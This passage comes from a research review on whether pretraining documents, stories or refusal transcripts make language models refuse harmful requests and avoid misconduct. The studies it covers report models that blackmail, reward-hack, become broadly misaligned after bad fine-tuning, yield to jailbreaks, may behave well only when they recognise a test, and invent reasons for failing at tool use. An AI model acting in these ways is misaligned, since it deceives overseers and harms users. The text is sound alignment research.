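Tice and colleagues compared three kinds of description. Their main experiments used short documents, each about an AI in a particular high-stakes situation. For this comparison, they added two collections of fiction. One consisted of classic novels and stories rewritten to include a cheerful, loyal AI. In its version of *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has an AI companion. The other collection followed a virtuous character, identified only by a special token, through many places, periods and conflicts.

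| Text | Number of items | Total tokens | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario documents | 14.9 million | about 11 billion | about 740 |
| Special-token stories | 28,872 | 346 million | about 12,000 |
| Rewritten classics | 5,219 | 881 million | about 169,000 |

The first row includes the documents about badly behaved AIs, although this comparison excluded them. A million tokens is enough for about 1,360 scenario documents, 84 special-token stories or 6 rewritten classics.

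The researchers added each kind of text to midtraining, where it made up 1% to 2% of the tokens. All the models had trained on web text with most pages about AI removed. Scenario documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 31% to about 2% on the questions that had matching documents, and from 22% to about 1% on the others. Both kinds of fiction did much worse, and the researchers call the results for stories negative.

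The researchers suggest several reasons. They wrote the scenario documents from the test's questions, so the documents resemble the test. Nearly every sentence in the documents also concerns what the AI does and why, whereas most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people. And a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too weak to generalise from a kind companion on a raft to an AI that could escape its developers' control.

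The length of the classics probably made this worse. The context window in midtraining was 16,384 tokens, so a book of 169,000 tokens fills more than ten windows, and the AI companion might barely appear in some of them. The special-token stories fit in a single window, so length can't explain why they also did badly.

Some of the scenario documents were themselves science fiction passages or summaries of film plots, though short and to the point, so the result does not show that fiction is ineffective in general. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail and other misconduct, even though they did not resemble the tests. Those experiments used a more capable model, and the instructions for the stories made the AI's conduct the main subject, whereas the virtuous character in the fiction that failed was often a minor one.

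Tice and colleagues used the special token to test whether a model could learn a good character other than "an AI assistant". When the prompt identified the model as the special token, it chose fewer misaligned actions than the model trained on unfiltered web text. They treat this as some evidence that a developer can attach good conduct to a new persona.

The evidence is weak, though. The result should be compared with a filtered model given the same prompt but not trained on the stories, rather than with the unfiltered model, because removing pages about AI had already lowered the rate considerably. The researchers want a version in which the special token appears in short scenario documents like the others, which would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the long stories.

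If the idea works, a new persona might help with refusal because it would not be associated with the web's stories about scheming robots. But a company that renamed the assistant might lose this benefit, just as it might lose the benefit of documents that name Claude.

### Tests on harmful requests

A brief search found no experiment that trains one model on transcripts of refusals and another on matched descriptions of refusals, then counts how many harmful requests each refuses. The nearest work, *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), measured resistance to harmful requests but used chats and stories together.

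They trained small add-ons to language models on about 18,000 machine-written documents, or 45 million tokens. Some were chats in which an unnamed assistant advises a user on a difficult problem, and others were stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The researchers also trained a second add-on on similar chats and stories based on a handbook about working carefully, which had no ethical content. They then subtracted the second from the first:

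new weights = old weights + α × (constitution add-on − handbook add-on)

Here α sets the strength. The subtraction is meant to remove what the two sets of documents share, such as their style, and leave the values.

Their main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. In one kind of attack, another language model works towards a harmful goal over several turns of conversation. The share of these attacks that failed rose by about 15 percentage points with the constitution add-on alone, and by about 30 with the version that included the subtraction. Text with no harmful requests can therefore make a model much harder to exploit, but refusals of harmless requests also rose by 10 to 18 points.

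The handbook add-on made the model easier to attack, even though its documents were innocuous. Training on articles about refusals could likewise weaken the refusals a model already has. If transcripts of refusals beat such articles in a future comparison, the articles may have taught nothing, or they may have taught something useful that this weakening offset. Researchers would need neutral transcripts and neutral articles to tell the difference.

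Lowet and Kurzeja first tried something closer to demonstrated refusal. They trained add-ons on harmful requests that the assistant had turned down, contrasted with successful jailbreaks. These add-ons did poorly against new kinds of jailbreak, so the researchers switched to advice and stories. They mention this only briefly and give no figures. The switch changed the subject matter as well as the format, and the advice chats still consist of an assistant's actual replies. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that refusals are the best data for training a model to refuse.

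A useful follow-up could use the same materials to train one add-on only on the chats and another only on the stories, each with its own handbook version to subtract. This would compare the two formats on real attacks. It would still leave out transcripts of refusals, but it would take little extra work because the researchers already have the documents.

### Why different formats won

| Comparison | What varied | What the test measured | Which did better |
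|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Description with or without quoted replies | Whether bad conduct stayed within a marked mode | With quoted replies |
| Kutasov and colleagues | The same content as documents or as chats | Recall, made-up claims and open-ended answers about values | Documents, but only slightly on open-ended answers |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Reports or demonstrated answers | Compassion for animals in written answers | Reports, with 27 times as many tokens |
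| Tice and colleagues | Short scenario documents or long stories | Choice between two actions in a dilemma | Scenario documents |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the losing formats differed between experiments. Anthropic's documents beat chats in which an assistant describes itself, and the short scenarios beat longer descriptions, so neither result counts against demonstrations. Only the experiments on the special mode and on animal welfare compared demonstrations with descriptions, and they favoured opposite formats. The special mode experiment deserves much more weight because it gave both formats the same number of training tokens.

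In three of the four comparisons, the format that did better was also the one more like the test. Documents full of facts did best on questions about facts, and documents about dilemmas did best on dilemmas. In the experiment with the special mode, the quoted replies resembled the conversations later used to try to corrupt the model. The exception is the animal welfare test. It requires written answers to questions, so the chats should have done better, but the reports did better, though they also contained far more text. The best format therefore probably depends on the model's task.

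Transcripts have an advantage for teaching a model to refuse phishing requests, because refusing means writing a reply, at least when the requests are similar to those in training. The case for transcripts is weaker for unfamiliar requests. Demonstrated refusals did poorly against new jailbreaks in the early attempts at constitutional adapters, and Anthropic's transcripts of resisted temptation had little effect unless the assistant explained itself well. For unfamiliar requests, the reasons in a text may matter more than whether it is a transcript or an article, but none of the four comparisons varied the reasons separately from the format.

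## Whether the effects last and reach new situations

After pretraining or midtraining, developers post-train a model before releasing it, and customers may fine-tune it again. Users then make requests that no training text covered. Adding text about refusals early in training is therefore worthwhile only if some of its effect survives later training and extends to situations beyond those in the text.

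### When to start showing refusals

Sam's timing study comes from five of the researchers behind Safety Pretraining and reuses that project's refusal dialogues, rewritten pages and moral lessons. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model trained on the safety material from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages until the safety material was added, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. A fourth trained only on safe pages throughout. All four then had the same instruction tuning, which included refusals.

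The tests counted harmful answers to harmful requests, so they come close to measuring refusal. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models, with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam, which discards continuations likely to lead to a warning tag.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further tuning on maths | 0% or 20% | 0% |
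| GCG attacks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The model that read only safe pages was the least safe base model, as in the original project. Among the others, starting safety data slightly late usually worked best with ordinary sampling. The researchers suggest that a model may learn more from safety data once it has a grasp of language and general facts. Early starts worked well with SafeBeam, which relies on the model having learned a strong link between harmful text and the tag. Early starts also made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart in the models' internal activity. This didn't make the models safer with ordinary sampling, so a model can apparently distinguish harmful text well without refusing more often.

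Starting early didn't cause over-refusal with ordinary sampling. On everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, early starts led to slightly more refusals, but the remaining answers were more often helpful. Average scores on general benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that started at 0% scored highest.

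A later start also means less safety material. The model that began receiving it 60% of the way through pretraining had 240 billion tokens left, compared with 600 billion for the model that received it from the beginning. Sam argues that timing itself must matter, because more safety material didn't consistently make the models safer. But quantity alone could produce the same pattern if a model can have too much of this material. Training several models on the same number of refusals, placed at different points in pretraining, would show whether timing matters on its own.

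The study also can't show how long the effect of early refusals lasts, because every model that received safety material kept receiving it until pretraining ended. It does suggest that pretraining needn't include refusals from the first token. Minder and colleagues similarly found that reflections protected models from attacks about equally well whether they came early or late.

### Practice at refusing in unfamiliar settings

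Demonstrations can work very well in situations similar to the training examples and much less well in others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged temptations like those in its honeypot evaluations, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations unlike those it was trained on, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

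The same researchers had more success when they varied the setting. They used reinforcement learning on chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries a jailbreak. In some of these chats, they added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts, including some written to make helping seem acceptable. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Models trained with these additions improved slightly but significantly faster on honeypot evaluations.

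Practice at handling harmful requests can therefore carry over to situations where nobody asks for harm. The model wrote its own replies in this training, so the result isn't direct evidence about demonstrated refusals. But a developer could easily add the same variety to refusal transcripts, for example by putting the phishing request in the middle of a task where the AI has access to a company's email system.

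### Descriptions after ordinary post-training

The best evidence that the effects of descriptions last comes from Tice and colleagues, who gave all their models the same post-training, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. They also varied when the documents about AI behaviour appeared. Some models trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, while others trained on about 500 million, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it.

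The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on questions with matching documents. The tests after post-training used a prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1% | 9% |
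| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74% | 43% |

Aligned documents still gave a large advantage after post-training. On questions without matching documents, the rates were 7% with aligned documents throughout and 31% with none. But post-training removed most of the documents' effect on the personality tests.

The late documents did nearly as well as the early ones with less than a tenth of the text. A commenter on the forum version of Tice and colleagues' paper had asked whether the effect persisted because of the documents' content or their early position. The commenter suggested training an ordinary finished base model on the same documents, and gave even odds that the effect would persist about as well. The model that saw the documents only after midtraining is close to that experiment, and its result is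 partial evidence that the effect persists because of content.

When documents about misaligned AIs appeared throughout, the post-trained model behaved better than one with no added documents, but when they appeared late, it behaved worse. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. However, part of the improvement came before post-training, while the model was still being trained on these documents in midtraining. The researchers have no clear explanation for that, and with one training run per version, chance may have contributed.

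The 9% is a poor guide to refusal because of two features of the post-training. First, its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. The documents therefore kept their influence on a subject that post-training hardly covered. Misuse examples directly teach models to refuse harmful requests, so earlier articles about refusal would add less. Second, the post-training included more multiple-choice practice, which kept the models familiar with the test's format.

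The advantage also survived further harmless training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on another 1.9 million conversations of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, and the misalignment rates stayed about the same. But in Safety Pretraining, training on a little maths brought back much of the harmful behaviour that instruction tuning had suppressed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animal welfare also lost their advantage over chats after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had added about 5 million tokens to a model that was already an assistant, and their test required written answers. Any of these differences could explain why the effect faded, and nobody has tested how long the effects of articles about refusals would last.

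### Later training that teaches bad conduct

Descriptions of good AIs did not reliably protect models from later harmful training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four main versions developed emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow narrow bad training, and no choice of pretraining data consistently helped. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

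O'Brien and colleagues did reduce the damage from the same kinds of bad advice, by teaching a 120-billion-parameter model to attribute the advice to a special mode. The documents Tice and colleagues used gave the model no such explanation for the bad advice. But Tice and colleagues also used much smaller models, and the special mode didn't work reliably at other sizes, so the two results don't show that the explanation made the difference.

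*Shallow Beliefs* provides a clearer warning, because its documents initially appeared to work. After training on about 200 million tokens that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters expressed this view in answers to direct questions, related tasks and debates. It still became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests taught it to hack. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over several runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without training on the documents. Simply stating in the training prompts that hacking was acceptable prevented most of the misalignment.

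The researchers think documents can form new associations more easily than they can override old ones. To test this, they wrote 59 million tokens of documents linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Models that were trained on these documents and then learned to reward hack gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Articles about refusals would usually strengthen an association the model already has, so they may work better than documents defending reward hacking. But the articles might still fail to protect a model from a customer who fine-tunes it to comply with every request.

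### Rules that only the documents cover

Post-training can't demonstrate every refusal, so developers hope that documents will cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested a version of this idea with the charter for ship dispatchers. Their documents covered all seven clauses, but the later examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the rates were 37% and 26%.

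Some of the documents showed dispatchers applying those two clauses. When the researchers replaced these documents with an equal amount of description, the improvement shrank in both models. They give the reductions as factors of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which probably means 73% and 35%. This is some of the best evidence that demonstrations within documents matter, although it comes from an invented shipping business and mostly from single training runs.

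The documents helped even less in a second experiment, which used an invented programming language called Python 4. In this language, every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning demonstrated four of the language's eight special rules. As fine-tuning continued, the models followed those four rules more often and the other four less often.

If refusal works the same way, a model trained on transcripts about phishing and malware, and on articles about forged invoices, would refuse requests for forged invoices less reliably than requests for phishing or malware. The articles would help more if they quoted an assistant's reply. However, refusal may extend to new cases more easily, because phishing and forgery are both fraud, while Python 4's double semicolons give no clue to its other rules.

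### Opposite results after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning now makes up much of post-training, and Anthropic and OpenAI came to different conclusions about whether documents still matter after it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- one trained only on general chats and tasks
- one trained on documents about Claude's constitution, then on the same general data
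- one trained on those documents, then on high-quality examples of avoiding harm
- one trained on those documents, then on good answers to questions about its values

The researchers then trained all four models with reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. The benefits of the documents and good chats persisted on the honeypot evaluations, the questions about the constitution and a broader automated assessment. The researchers describe the effect on reinforcement learning as positive and say it produced a better final model.

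OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (340 million tokens). It trained a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs and gave a third copy neither set. It then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training to see the effect of the documents alone.

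The three models, trained on documents about good AIs, documents about bad AIs, or neither, came out in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, though the gaps were smaller than in the original work. The order did not hold in chats, where the good-AI and bad-AI models scored about the same on five of seven tests. The good-AI model did better on blackmail, and the bad-AI model did better on a benchmark of concern for human welfare. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither. The three had similar average scores in tests where they worked as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt them to cheat.

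One chat test measured compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. Complying probably meant declining some requests, but the results don't separate refusals from other behaviour. Anthropic's tests of whether the effects last didn't isolate refusals either.

### Why the results might differ

The main experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
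|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs facing dilemmas | Claude's constitution and, in some experiments, stories | Some of Tice and colleagues' documents |
| Amount | 500 million to 5.5 billion tokens | 14 million tokens in one experiment with stories, more in others | 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Chats, then reinforcement learning on avoiding harm | Reasoning training without safety |
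| Tests | Multiple choice | Honeypots, questions and automated audits | Multiple choice, chats and agent tasks |

**Type of evaluation.** OpenAI ran very different tests on the same models, so its results show directly that the choice of test matters. Tice and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and found an effect. OpenAI also found an effect on multiple-choice questions, which resolves much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. How closely the questions match the documents seems to matter too, because OpenAI found a smaller gap on the textbook questions, which had the same format but no matching documents.

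The type of test doesn't explain the disagreement with Anthropic, whose models had to act. But OpenAI and Anthropic both used versions of the same blackmail scenario, and documents about good AIs reduced blackmail in both. In OpenAI's experiment, documents about bad AIs also reduced it, though by less. Anthropic reported no such comparison, so some of its improvement might have come from reading about AI conduct of any kind.

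Testing a model only by asking about its values can miss large differences in its behaviour. In the charter experiment, a few conflicting examples led the model to abandon the charter in most of its decisions, but Baines and colleagues found that it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before. In agent tests, a drop in ability can look like a principled refusal. Google DeepMind's researchers found that a model that had become worse at using tools could invent a reason for not using them.

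**Document content.** Anthropic's documents explained the values of a particular assistant, while OpenAI's described various AIs in dilemmas. A model plausibly gets more lasting guidance from an account of its own character. Google DeepMind's documents named Gemini and gave reasons for its conduct, and they improved most of its results in unfamiliar situations. But nobody has used Anthropic's documents in OpenAI's training, or OpenAI's documents in Anthropic's, so this explanation is untested.

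**Volume.** OpenAI said that 340 million tokens may have been too few. This looks like the weakest explanation, since Anthropic reduced misconduct with only 14 million tokens of fiction, and OpenAI's documents clearly affected answers to multiple-choice questions. Baines and colleagues varied their documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that small changes in the fine-tuning examples usually mattered more than volume. The volume relative to later training could still matter, but none of these comparisons varied that ratio systematically.

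The effects of documents might last only when later training rewards the conduct they describe. This would fit the results from Anthropic, which trained on avoiding harm, and from OpenAI, which didn't. It would also make the effects of documents about refusal more likely to last, because developers nearly always include refusals in post-training. Documents can have some effect without safety training, since they changed the answers of Tice and colleagues' base models. It is unknown whether safety training keeps the effect from fading during long training on other tasks.

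The shipping experiment shows how training without a clear moral lesson can weaken a motive. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model on decisions where the most profitable choice also followed the charter. With supervised fine-tuning, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8, and the model mostly chose profit. When the model could reason first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then chose profit anyway. Repeating OpenAI's experiment with safety tasks added to the reinforcement learning would test this explanation directly.

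OpenAI's models also weren't trained on chats that showed the good conduct described in the documents. Google DeepMind found that such chats helped on all its safety tests and that documents often added a further benefit. Anthropic's fiction reduced misconduct with only general chats afterwards, so the initial effect doesn't require targeted demonstrations, but they might be needed for it to last through reasoning training. Anthropic's four versions can't settle this, because all had the same reinforcement learning on avoiding harm and none had the good chats without the documents.

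Documents about AIs in laboratories and staged dilemmas might teach a model to notice when it is being tested. It could then behave well in honeypots and less well elsewhere. Anthropic's models finished pretraining before the blackmail scenario became public, so they couldn't have remembered it, but they might still have recognised that it was artificial. OpenAI's deception test used real ChatGPT conversations, which should be harder to recognise as a test, and the two kinds of documents gave similar results. Test recognition could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that the conversations were too unlike the documents.

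Google DeepMind checked the realism of the scenarios in one of its four tests to make models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. None of these groups compared how often models with and without the documents recognised a test, so the evidence can't show whether the documents improved conduct or only helped models recognise tests. For refusal, researchers could compare a phishing request from a public test set with the same request hidden in a day's worth of ordinary office work. If articles about refusals helped only with the request from the test set, the model would probably have learned to recognise the test.
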